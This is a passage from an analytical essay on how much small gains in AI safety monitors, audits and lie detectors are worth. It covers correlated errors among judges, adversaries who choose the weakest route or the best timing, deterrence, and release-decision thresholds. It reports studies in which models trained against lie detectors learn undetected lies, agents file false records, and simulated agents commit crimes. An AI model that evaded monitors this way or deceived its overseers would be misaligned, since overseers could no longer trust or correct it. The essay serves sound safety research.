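This panel of nine judges is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On this task and two related ones, the best single judge did about as well as the panel's majority vote or better.

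Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. A safety monitor also doesn't need a majority, since one correct flag can be enough. But both majority voting and acting on a single flag fail when all the judges get a case wrong.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) examines decisions closer to those a safety monitor makes. It covers 560 actions by AI agents that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a production database. Yang compared four language-model judges with a much simpler layer of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. One judge missed 59 of the actions, and the table shows how much each of two additions would have helped.

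| Added safeguard | Misses alone | Missed by both if errors were independent | Missed by both in the test | Share of the first judge's misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another judge from the same company | 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 30 of 59 (51%) |
| Rule layer | 13.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 52 of 59 (88%) |

The two judges are very close to the hypothetical pair above that each miss 10% of cases, except that the correlation between their misses is about 0.43 instead of 0.5. The rule layer is less accurate than the added judge but contributes far more. Using a judge from a different company, DeepSeek, helped much less than using a different method. DeepSeek's misses had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with those of the other judges, within the range that Yang found among the others.

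Yang cautions that the data do not establish that rules and judges err independently. Yang detected no correlation between their errors, but for most pairs the uncertainty was too large to rule out a substantial one. On a set of cases from another team, which were difficult for all the safeguards, the rule layer's errors were about halfway between independent and fully shared. Independence also does not make up for poor coverage, since the rule layer missed 53% on cases involving cloud services, which it was not designed for.

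Yang also found that adding a pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's own misses by 20%. But the pack caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed, so its marginal value was zero. Judged only by the rule layer's score, the upgrade would have looked like a success. This is a single pack of rules, and other upgrades may do better.

Nanda's argument depends on evidence about tools that read internal states, and that evidence is encouraging but limited. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe correlated less with a text classifier than two text classifiers did with each other, and that a probe and a text classifier together were more robust than either alone. Alfano and colleagues describe such pairings as common, because probes alone have tended to be less accurate than language-model classifiers. In Gao's experiments, adding internal states reduced misses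 on two tasks but not on the one closest to real danger. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) left open whether some dangerous states can be detected only by reading a model's internals.

### Why safeguards miss the same cases

Two tools can make correlated errors just because some cases are harder than others, even if the tools share no code or data and neither influences the other. Suppose 10% of dangerous cases are hard and the rest are easy. Each tool misses 73% of the hard cases and 3% of the easy ones, or 10% overall, and within each group their errors are independent. Both tools then miss the same 5.4% of dangerous cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.49.

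Alotaibi and Ahmed found a striking example in a set of seven safeguards around one open model. They recorded which of 100 harmful requests testers could get past each safeguard, and correlated the results. No pair of safeguards had a correlation measurably higher than 0.62. But two independent rounds of testing on the same model with no safeguards at all also had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests were easier to get through than others. A high correlation is therefore not proof that two safeguards share a flaw. (The testers adapted their requests to each safeguard, so these figures are not the ρ in the formula, which requires identical inputs.)

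Studies differ on how much of the correlation comes from difficulty. Among pairs that did not include a separate guard model, Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71% of it to difficulty. Yang's estimates run from 32% to 62%, depending on the method, while Kohli attributes only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main task to difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, whereas the other two studies measured it by how AI systems performed. A mistake that nearly all language models make but people don't would therefore count as difficulty in Yang's measure and as a shared error in Kohli's.

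Language models learn from similar data by similar methods, which may explain why judges from different companies make the same mistakes. Safeguards can also share errors because they depend on the same model. A probe reads the internal states of the model it protects, and a likelihood filter uses that model's predictions, so an input that the model processes incorrectly may cause both to fail. An interpretability tool may also fail because its user makes a mistake, as in AuditBench when agents had strong evidence and still missed the hidden behaviour.

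Dung and Mai looked for shared causes of failure in seven methods for training or modifying models to be safe. They considered seven conditions that could defeat these methods, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that learns early in its training to fake good behaviour. In their analysis, training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor all need few resources but fail under almost all the same conditions. Representation engineering, which includes steering, fails under only two of the seven. Debate fails under only one of those two, so the only weakness they share is that a model may generalise from its training in dangerous ways.

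This weakly supports including interpretability among the safeguards. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of measurement. Counting shared conditions doesn't show how likely each one is. Their table is also inconsistent with their text in one place: they suggest in the text that a method called iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. One of the two conditions that make representation engineering fail is early deception, the danger that many people most want interpretability to detect.

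### Measuring marginal value

Because separate hit rates do not determine a tool's marginal value, researchers need to run the existing safeguards and the new tool on the same dangerous cases, and report how many each combination catches. The calculation is then simple:

marginal value = caught only by the new tool / (caught only by the new tool + missed by everything)

The false-alarm rate of the combined safeguards matters as much, and testing each safeguard separately can give a wrong estimate of it too. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the results for individual safeguards to predict that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. A fair comparison would hold total false alarms constant and give the existing safeguards the same extra budget as the new tool, because running a monitor again might achieve as much as adding the tool.

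Researchers also have to say what counts as a catch. In Yang's study, adding a fourth judge to three others seemed to catch 21 more dangerous actions, but in eight of those cases the fourth judge had only asked for human review. Those eight count as catches only if a competent person would be available to respond.

Better safeguards make a new tool's marginal value harder to measure, because they leave fewer misses for it to catch. Yang's first judge missed 59 of 560 dangerous actions, and the rule layer caught 52 of those 59. Even with that many misses, the true share that the rule layer catches is uncertain, between about 77% and 95%. If the judge had missed only 1% of dangerous actions, Yang would have needed about 5,900 dangerous actions to get 59 misses.

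Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical software requires. Suppose two safeguards each miss one dangerous case in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same case about once in a million, but confirming that with 95% confidence would take about three million dangerous test cases with no joint misses.

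## Average performance and performance against an adversary

Testing two safeguards on three million cases can show that they rarely fail together on similar cases. But an adversary who can choose the case may pick one unlike any in the test. A safeguard's average performance can therefore differ from its performance against an adversary, and improving one may not improve the other.

In the average case, dangerous cases come from a fixed distribution, such as a random sample of past traffic, and the safeguard has no influence on which cases arrive. In the adversarial case, an opponent learns something about the safeguard and then picks the case. Suppose dangerous cases come in several kinds. Kind 1 makes up a share p₁ of them and the safeguard has a hit rate of h₁ on it, and so on. Then:

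average miss rate = p₁ × (1 − h₁) + p₂ × (1 − h₂) + …

adversarial miss rate = the largest of (1 − h₁), (1 − h₂), …

The adversarial formula assumes an opponent who knows every hit rate and can use any kind of case. Most real opponents know less and do worse.

The two figures can differ greatly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied simulated humanoids that had learned to stand without falling. From random starting positions, a typical one fell about once in 110,000 trials. A search program found a fall in about 33 trials, because it had learned from earlier, clumsier versions of the humanoid which positions were difficult. With a simulated car, random testing found a crash in about 1,000 trials and the search found one in about five. The method works only if the earlier versions fail in similar ways to the final one.

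### The weakest route

Suppose a dangerous model can do harm by three routes, and a monitor catches 90% of attempts on the first, 70% on the second and 30% on the third. If attempts are spread evenly, the monitor catches 63% of them. A model that knows these rates will take the third route and get through 70% of the time.

| Improvement | Average hit rate | Hit rate against an informed opponent |
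|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 30% |
| First route, from 90% to 100% | 67% | 30% |
| Third route, from 30% to 40% | 67% | 40% |
| Third route, from 30% to 90% | 83% | 70% |

Improving the first route by ten points makes it perfect and removes 9% of the average misses, but it doesn't lower the informed opponent's chance of success. Improving the third route by ten points cuts that chance by a seventh. Further improvement to the third route stops helping against this opponent once it is better guarded than the second, because the opponent then switches to the second (last row).

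The average also depends on the mix of routes the test's designers chose. If 80% of the test cases use the first route, 15% the second and 5% the third, the same monitor scores 84%. Similarly, if a tool's gains shrink on harder targets, as in AuditBench, most of its average gain may come from routes that a careful opponent would avoid. In the extreme case, a blind spot that contains 10% of dangerous cases lowers the average by 10 points, but an opponent who finds it can put every attempt there.

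This changes where a developer should direct its effort. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. The best policy is to spend where the money has the highest impact when the threat is chance events, but to spread it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is a strategic opponent.

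But the route with the lowest hit rate is not always the one to fix. Suppose the third route is so difficult that only one in ten unnoticed attempts works, while every unnoticed attempt on the second route works. The opponent then succeeds 7% of the time on the third route and 30% on the second, so the second needs the better monitor.

Opponents can also find out things that the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. Preparing heavily for one plan would save 900,000 of those lives if the attacker used that plan, and preparing partly for both would save 800,000 whichever plan the attacker used. Preparing only for B is better if the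 attacker simply picks the plan more likely to succeed. But if the attacker can discover in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, preparing only for B saves 540,000 lives on average, while preparing for both saves 576,000.

Brown and Cox add that producing a risk estimate can make it wrong. Attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a forecast. If they read the defender's ranking of likely attacks and avoid those at the top, the ranking is no longer accurate.

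Learning from failure helps an attacker even more. In Lohn's model, an attacker whose attempts are independent needs about 4,600 on average to get past ten defences that each fail 43% of the time. If the attacker learns how to beat a defence after one failed try, 20 attempts are enough.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research measured one system both ways in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022). The paper studied settings where a system must not fail catastrophically even once while in use, with injuries in fiction as a harmless substitute for catastrophes. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced a physical injury to a character.

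The researchers then tried to improve the classifier by adversarial training, in which people look for cases a system gets wrong and developers train it on them. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier let through, and another language model paraphrased them. In a later round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

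| Measurement | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time for a contractor to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time for a contractor to find a miss without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

On average cases, the filter had a hit rate of 99.9% from the start, partly because it rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This was acceptable because the story generator could try again. Adversarial training did not visibly change the hit rate, but two misses are too few to show much. The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so training might have halved or doubled it without anyone being able to tell.

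The training clearly helped against an adversary. Finding a miss without the tool took 2.2 times as long after training (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). Random testing turned up only one miss in about 50,000 snippets, but a contractor with the tool could still produce one in under half an hour.

The value of doubling the average time it takes to find a miss depends on how long the adversary keeps searching. Suppose contractors using the tool find misses at a constant average rate. Someone who gives up after five minutes would succeed 32% of the time before the training and 17% after. For someone who spends an hour, the chance falls only from 99% to 90%, and for someone who spends a whole day, the training makes no practical difference.

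The times also depend on the attackers and their methods. The contractors tended to find borderline or ambiguous injuries, while members of the research team, using other tactics, got more blatant ones past the filter. Someone with a better method might need far less time than those measured. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger classifier to do substantially better, since theirs was small even for 2022.

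### When a better hit rate deters

The opponents described so far attack regardless of their chances of success. An agent with something to lose may decide not to attack, so a small gain in the hit rate could remove the whole risk by deterring it.

Suppose an agent gains G if it misbehaves undetected, loses L if caught, and gets nothing either way if it behaves. With a hit rate of h, misbehaving is worth (1 − h) × G − h × L on average. This is negative, so the agent refrains, once:

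h > G / (G + L)

The table applies this threshold to the gain from 50% to 60% in the invented example, treating the figures as a monitor's hit rates.

| Loss if caught | Threshold | With a 50% hit rate | With a 60% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4G | 20% | Refrains | Refrains |
| 0.8G | 55.6% | Misbehaves | Refrains |
| 0.25G | 80% | Misbehaves | Misbehaves |

The ten-point improvement changes the agent's choice only if L is between about 0.67G and G. When L is 0.8G, for example, the new monitor deters the agent and the old one doesn't. When L is 4G, both deter it. When L is 0.25G, neither does, although the new one catches more of the attempts. The usual calculation, in which the new monitor removes a fifth of the misses, is wrong when the agent is deterred, because then there are no attempts to miss.

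False alarms weaken deterrence. If the monitor wrongly flags a well-behaved agent at a rate of f, and the developer penalises the agent each time, then the agent loses f × L on average even when it behaves, and the threshold rises to (G + f × L) / (G + L). With the example's false-alarm rate of 10% and a loss of 0.8G, the threshold is exactly 60%, which the new monitor only just reaches.

#### What the agent must believe

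The threshold applies to the hit rate that the agent expects. In the economic model in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), agents offend only if they anticipate a monitoring rate below some threshold. A secret improvement therefore deters nobody, while a poor monitor may deter an agent that overestimates it. A developer that wants deterrence has to reveal something about its monitor, which may also help an opponent find where the monitor is weakest. Deterrence also depends on whether the developer can commit to a monitoring policy. If monitoring works so well that nobody misbehaves, it begins to look like a waste of money, and an agent might expect the developer to cut it.

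Some evidence suggests that current models respond to information about oversight, but only weakly. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on tasks such as filling in a tax return or a medical claim from given facts. Telling the models they were being evaluated reduced the share of false records from 32.4% to 25.4% on average, though most of the decreases were inconsistent across repeated runs. A notice that someone might check the record had no consistent effect.

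#### What the agent must want

Deterrence also requires the agent to weigh G against L. Qi and colleagues found little sign of this. Changes in the stakes had mixed effects. Adding a sentence to the prompt that gave the model or its client an interest in the outcome should have raised G, but it lowered the share of false records from 36.7% to 32.5%. This may be weak evidence about a model with strong aims of its own, because a sentence in a prompt might not change what the model is trying to achieve.

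Punishment did no better in the simulated town of *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), where AI agents, all running on Grok models, could steal, assault each other and set fire to buildings. In one of the paper's studies, a single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes in every run and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Half the time, a sanctioned agent committed its next crime within about an hour of simulated time.

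More certain detection may have deterred the other agents. When a shared record of every action was available as proof, 92% of crime reports led to a finding against the offender, compared with 42% when reports relied on witnesses. Four of five pairs of runs had fewer crimes with the record, which would happen by chance about 19% of the time. The experiment was a harsh test of deterrence, because the researchers had prompted the main offender to cause conflict. Blocking harmful actions before they took effect prevented every crime, including 341 attempts in 18 runs. This works whatever an agent believes or wants, provided the rules identify the harmful action. Hyland-Wood and colleagues were testing a system they had helped to design, but they registered their plans in advance and published the data.

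Even an agent that weighs consequences may have little to lose. If developers are about to replace a model anyway, it loses almost nothing by being shut down early. A criminal who loses one account can open another. If success would give an agent lasting control over its own future, G may be much larger than any penalty. When the loss is 0.01G, the threshold is 99%.

#### What the agent must be unable to choose

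The formula uses a single hit rate, but an agent with several routes needs only one that is worth taking. With a threshold of 55.6%, the monitor in the earlier example deters attempts on the first two routes but not the third. An agent can also choose when to act. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who acts only on days when the chance of success is high enough. A monitor with an average hit rate of 60% will not deter such an attacker if the rate falls below the threshold at weekends.

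Deterrence also doesn't change the agent's aims. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be caught may misbehave as soon as it gets a better opportunity, and in the meantime its clean record makes it look safe.

### Training a model with a lie detector

Developers can also use a detector during training, hoping to make the model honest, but the model may instead learn to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied which conditions lead to each result in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

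The experiment used about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a lie. In one question, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The detector was a probe on a model's internal states. The scoring simulated human raters who preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector flagged it: 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. An undetected lie therefore scores one point more than the truth, and a detected lie scores two points less. With these scores, the deterrence formula gives a threshold hit rate of one third.

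The actual threshold was much higher. Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, a method that samples several answers from the model and reinforces the ones that score best. The models lied in over 85% of their responses when the detector's hit rate was below about 75%. One model lied 93% of the time at a hit rate of 57%, while another lied only 8% of the time at a hit rate of 95%.

The formula fails because it treats the hit rate as fixed. The researchers measured the hit rate on lies from their dataset, but a model that tries out its own answers can discover which lies the detector misses, and on those the hit rate is close to zero. Results from a second training method, DPO, support this explanation. DPO trains the model on fixed pairs of answers, which gives it much less chance to search for lies the detector misses. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic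 hit rates.

Penalizing the model for drifting too far from the original, mostly honest model also helped. When the detector's hit rate was about 70%, a strong penalty reduced lying towards zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of responses were undetected lies.

Even the honest models had an incentive to lie, since an undetected lie always scored best. A reward model scores answers during training. Cundy and Gleave think detectors with high hit rates worked because they missed too few lies for the reward model to learn to score undetected lies highly. A larger reward model might learn this from fewer examples, so it was unclear whether the method would still work in larger systems.

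*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested lie detector oversight on models with up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector hit rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses in the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, to 14% in the largest. This decline with model size was clear for Llama models when the hit rate was 80% or more, and less clear below that.

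Larger reward models were better at favouring undetected lies when the detector's hit rate was 80% or lower. But larger models were also more honest before this stage of training began, and that outweighed the effect. This is less reassuring than if the detector had become harder to fool, because a large model that started out deceptive would not have the same advantage.

The 14% may look odd beside a 99% hit rate, partly because the researchers counted a lie as detected only if the detector's score was above 0.999, a stricter threshold than the one used in training. In the 2025 study, that threshold caught only about 80% of the lies in the dataset, so 14% is not the share of responses that would have got past the more sensitive detector.

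False alarms were a larger practical problem. Detectors worked well when their training examples resembled the answers they later judged. But in some tests, a detector trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of a model's truthful answers when set to catch a high share of its deceptive ones. Detectors trained on a different dataset flagged over 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models when set to catch 90% of deceptive ones. Surprisingly, penalising every flagged answer, including truthful ones, did not make the models significantly more deceptive.

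Both studies used lies that contradict facts in the prompt. Neither tested models that reason at length before answering, or lies that depend on information only the model has. In this set-up, improving a detector from 50% to 60% would help little with GRPO, because most models trained at either level would still lie. Improving it from 70% to 80% might turn a mostly deceptive model into a mostly honest one.

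### Which threats are adversarial

Shah and colleagues group the risks from AI partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user is the adversary. They treat the AI system as the adversary in misalignment, where it knowingly does something harmful that its developer did not intend. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. They also describe structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

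Average performance is the right measure for mistakes, as long as the test cases resemble real use. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. Deterrence doesn't prevent mistakes, because an agent that doesn't know it is doing harm can't decide to stop. An adversarial search can still help find rare mistakes efficiently. Uesato and colleagues show how to estimate the average failure rate from such a search by weighting each result according to how often that situation occurs in normal use.

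Misalignment is not always adversarial in this sense. Shah and colleagues also count as misaligned models that cause harm without trying to hide it, and models that have picked up something like an instinctive bias. A model that flatters every user, for example, isn't timing its flattery to escape the auditors' notice. The rate at which auditors catch realistic test models may be a fair guide to how often they would catch such a model, but not to how often they would catch one that knows about the audit and conceals its aims.

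Conversely, a process can exploit a detector's weaknesses without anyone intending it. In the lie-detector studies, training reinforced whatever scored well, so the models did not need a plan to deceive anyone. A developer can create similar pressure by retraining a model each time an audit flags it and releasing the first version that passes. If the retraining never removes the danger and each version has an independent chance of being caught, this is the same as the earlier case of ten attempts in which one miss is fatal. A dangerous version is almost certain to pass within ten tries, with or without the new tool.

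## Thresholds: when a small improvement changes nothing and when it changes a decision

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release a model that has passed its audit. Releasing a dangerous model causes an average loss of 1,000 units, including the harm to the public, while releasing a safe one causes no loss. Holding a model back causes a loss of 20 units, whether or not it is dangerous, because nobody gets to use it. If the chance that the model is dangerous is p, the average loss from releasing it is 1,000 × p, which is less than 20 only when p is below the break-even point of 2%.

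In the invented example, 5% of models are dangerous, so without an audit the developer should hold back every model. A clean result lowers the chance of danger to 2.8% with the old audit and 2.3% with the new one. Both figures are above the 2% threshold, so the developer should still hold back every model, whichever audit it uses. Ten more points would lower the chance to 1.7%, and the developer should then release the models that pass.

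| Hit rate | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | Best policy | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8% | Hold back every model | 20.0 |
| 60% | 2.3% | Hold back every model | 20.0 |
| 70% | 1.7% | Release cleared models | 17.6 |
| 80% | 1.2% | Release cleared models | 12.7 |

The decision switches at a hit rate of about 65%. Above that, ten more points save 4.9 units per model, because in every 10,000 models, another 50 dangerous ones cost 20 units each instead of 1,000. The rise from 60% to 70% saves only 2.4 units, since about half of it is needed to reach the break-even point. The rise from 50% to 60% saves nothing by itself, but it still helps if someone later builds on it.

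Whether the decision changes also depends on the base rate. With a break-even point of 2%, raising the hit rate from 50% to 60% changes the decision only if between about 3.5% and 4.4% of models are dangerous. Below that range, the old audit was already good enough to permit release, and above it, even the new audit isn't good enough. No developer knows its base rate that precisely, so developers would struggle to predict whether a ten-point gain will matter.

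The problem is worse when an audit reports only whether a model is "clean", because the developer can't tell which of the cleared models are more likely to be dangerous. An audit that also reports how suspicious each model looks can change a decision even when its hit rate alone would not. Suppose the least suspicious half of the cleared models contains only 60 of the 200 dangerous models that the new audit misses. Each model in that half then has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, so the developer can release that half and hold back the rest.

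### A better audit can lead to more danger

With a hit rate of 50% or 60%, the developer releases no models, and therefore no dangerous ones. With a hit rate of 70%, it releases 8,700 models out of 10,000, and 150 of them are dangerous. On the developer's figures this is the right choice, since releasing the 150 dangerous models loses 150,000 units and holding back all 8,700 would lose 174,000. But the better tool has increased the risk to the public, and people who get nothing from the new models are worse off.

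The improvement from 50% to 60% can have the same effect on a developer with a different break-even point. The next table keeps the loss from releasing a dangerous model at 1,000 units but varies the loss from holding a model back.

| Cost of holding a model back | Break-even point | Policy with the old audit | Policy with the new audit | Dangerous models released per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
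| 40 | 4% | Release cleared models | Release cleared models | 250 → 200 |
| 25 | 2.5% | Hold back every model | Release cleared models | 0 → 200 |
| 20 | 2% | Hold back every model | Hold back every model | 0 → 0 |

Earlier sections assumed that the developer releases whatever passes. The top row makes the same assumption, and in that row the new tool removes a fifth of the risk. The assumption is reasonable for a company under commercial pressure, but wrong for one that would have waited without the tool.

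Across an industry, these effects can cancel out. If developers' break-even points are spread evenly between 1% and 5%, the new tool changes the policy of about 14% of them. Developers who were already releasing cleared models now release fewer dangerous ones, but those that start releasing them because of the tool add some, and the total number of dangerous models released stays at about 135 per 10,000 audited. The number of safe models released rises from about 4,600 to 5,800, so the tool's only benefit is a larger number of useful models. A different spread of break-even points would give a different total, but any prediction that a better audit will make the public safer depends on how developers respond to it.

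The break-even point also depends on whose losses the developer counts. If it ignored half of the harm to everyone else, it might treat a dangerous release as a loss of 500 units and set its break-even point at 4% instead of 2%. It would then release cleared models under either audit, although it should hold them back under both if all the harm is counted. Making such a developer count all the harm would reduce the risk by more than the new tool does.

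### The value of information

An audit's value of information is the expected result of the best choice with the audit minus the expected result of the best choice without it. In the first table, the best choice without an audit loses 20 units per model. An audit with a hit rate of 50% or 60% is worth nothing, while a hit rate of 70% makes it worth 2.4 units and 80% makes it worth 7.3. A perfect audit, with no misses or false alarms, would be worth 19 units, because the developer would lose 20 units only on the 5% of models that are dangerous, an average of 1 unit per model.

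Evidence can be informative and still have no value in this sense. A clean result from the new audit lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 2.3% without changing what the developer should do. The value can't be negative for an ideal decision-maker, who can ignore evidence that doesn't help. But real people can do worse with information than without it, as some of the fact-checkers did when they saw an AI's mistaken verdicts.

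Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use this idea to judge tools that explain an AI model's behaviour. They object to scoring explanations by general qualities, such as how faithfully they describe the model, without asking what anyone will do with them. Their method begins with a particular decision. The researcher lists the possible facts, the available actions, a score for each combination and the probability of each fact beforehand, and then estimates three quantities:

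- The theoretical value is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with all the evidence in the case than with the base rates alone.
- The complementary value is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with all the evidence than with only the judgements that people already make unaided.
- The behavioural value is how much better real people do with the explanation than without it, which is the uplift of earlier sections.

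Researchers can estimate the theoretical value before they build any tool. If it is small, no explanation of the evidence will help much, because even using that evidence perfectly would hardly improve the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient and 0.5 for doing nothing, so a biopsy is right only when the chance of disease is above 50%. Using the patients' data perfectly would raise the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the doctor could score without the data.

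Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation computed entirely from evidence the decision-maker already has. For example, an ideal reader could work out everything in a heatmap of a review's important words from the review and the AI's prediction. Such explanations can help only because people fail to use all the evidence they have. The proof does not cover every white-box tool. A tool that reads a model's internal states could give even an ideal auditor new information if the auditor otherwise has only the model's transcripts.

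#### Two studies of people and one simulated audit

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two published experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI's prediction. Heatmaps of the important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 points. People had much room to improve, because their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value.

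But a heatmap that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points (3 to 10). Most of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanation's content, such as people reading more carefully or relying more on the AI. In an experiment that compared the real heatmap only with no heatmap, all 10 points would have looked like the tool's effect.

In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation, tried on two sets of reviews, changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. According to the reanalysis, this was because the explanations contained almost no information that people's own judgements lacked. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure, but they applied it after the results were known, so the claim still needs a proper test.

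Their third case is a small alignment audit. They trained two models on online comments and included toxic comments in the training data of only one. The AI model Qwen3-14B stood in for a human auditor and had to say which kind of model it was examining. The tool showed it between one and five of the most important concepts that a sparse autoencoder had found.

Three concepts gave an ideal auditor nearly all the useful information, and more added nothing. The simulated auditor gained nothing from one or two concepts, 2 points from three and 4 points from five. It was therefore using only part of what the tool showed, as some of the AuditBench agents did. Training this auditor better might help more than improving the tool. It is unknown how human auditors would have done. Telling whether a model's training data included toxic comments is also very different from discovering an aim the model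 is hiding.

#### Tools for different break-even points

When nobody knows how much weight to give each kind of error, Guo and colleagues suggest comparing sources of information across every possible break-even point. A source that is at least as valuable as another at every point is the better choice whatever the decision. The new audit meets this condition because it catches more dangerous models than the old one at the same false-alarm rate. Its advantage is zero at many break-even points but never negative.

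In other comparisons, the better tool depends on the developer's break-even point. Suppose a rival tool catches only 30% of dangerous models and raises false alarms on 1% of safe ones. A cautious developer with a break-even point of 3% should prefer the new audit. A model that the new audit clears has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, which is low enough to release, but a model that the rival clears has a 3.6% chance, which is too high. A developer that would lose a lot from delay, with a break-even point of 30%, should prefer the rival. It would release a model even after the new audit flagged it, because only 24% of those flags are right, but it would act on the rival's flags, 61% of which are right.

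### The argument that only very high reliability counts

Some people think that small improvements are worthless for the most powerful systems, whatever they do for ordinary release decisions. Put in full, the argument goes like this:

1. A superintelligent system with dangerous aims has to get past its safeguards only once, because people could not undo the result.
2. It would look for weaknesses in those safeguards and have many opportunities to use them.
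3. Imperfect safeguards would therefore fail sooner or later, and making them slightly better would only delay the failure.
4. So an improvement matters only if it makes the safeguards extremely reliable.
5. No existing line of research will make them that reliable.

If all of this is right, a tool that raises a hit rate from 50% to 60% contributes almost nothing to safety, and people should work on something else, such as preventing anyone from building superintelligence.

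Neel Nanda accepts the pessimism about existing research but not the conclusion. He roughly defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and gives several reasons to doubt that interpretability can provide it. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct account of a model's internals to check their findings against. Models also seem to contain many messy special cases alongside the tidy structures that researchers can describe. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be good evidence that a model is deceptive, but not finding one proves little, because nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%.

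He holds this view with some caution because it is a forecast about research that nobody has done yet. He particularly doubts that anyone can predict what a very large number of AI researchers working on the problem would discover.

Amodei is more hopeful. He would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims for it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In the CHIVE results, white-box tools added nothing beyond reading the conversation. This does not suggest that the 2027 goal is close, though Amodei's longer forecast allows several more years.

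He also says that success is not all-or-nothing, since each advance makes problems easier to find. But when he argues for export controls on chips, he says that a one- or two-year lead could decide whether an "AI MRI" essentially works by the time it is needed, which is a claim about a threshold. The two positions are compatible if nobody knows exactly how good the tool has to be.

#### Where the argument is weak

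One miss may be fatal with a superintelligence, but not with every dangerous system that comes before it. Nanda expects early transformative systems to be much easier to evaluate and control, and thinks safeguards for them would be valuable even if they stopped working later. If one catch in ten independent attempts is enough, as in the earlier example, raising the chance of catching each one from 50% to 60% cuts the chance of disaster about tenfold.

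A more basic problem is that "only extreme reliability matters" doesn't follow from "imperfect safeguards will fail". We might need a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe to feel safe, but a 60% chance is still better than 50%. This is true even if there are repeated attempts, as long as the 60% takes all of them into account. If it is instead the chance of stopping each attempt, the repetition does matter, and small gains at low rates achieve very little.

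The value of the gain then depends on what the developer would do without it. Suppose a superintelligent system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards. If the developer will build it regardless, raising the safeguards' chance of stopping the catastrophe from 50% to 60% reduces the risk from 5% to 4%, which is an enormous benefit. If the developer will build it only when the risk is below 0.1%, the safeguards must work more than 99% of the time, so the same improvement doesn't change its decision. People who say that only high reliability counts are often thinking about whether anyone should build such a system, while people who value small gains are often considering what happens if someone does.

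### Uncertainty turns a step into a slope

Even if there is a sharp threshold, nobody knows where it is. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* develops a picture from Chris Olah, who helped found both Anthropic and mechanistic interpretability. In Olah's picture, making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and each research advance makes success possible in some of the harder cases, which raises the overall chance of a good outcome.

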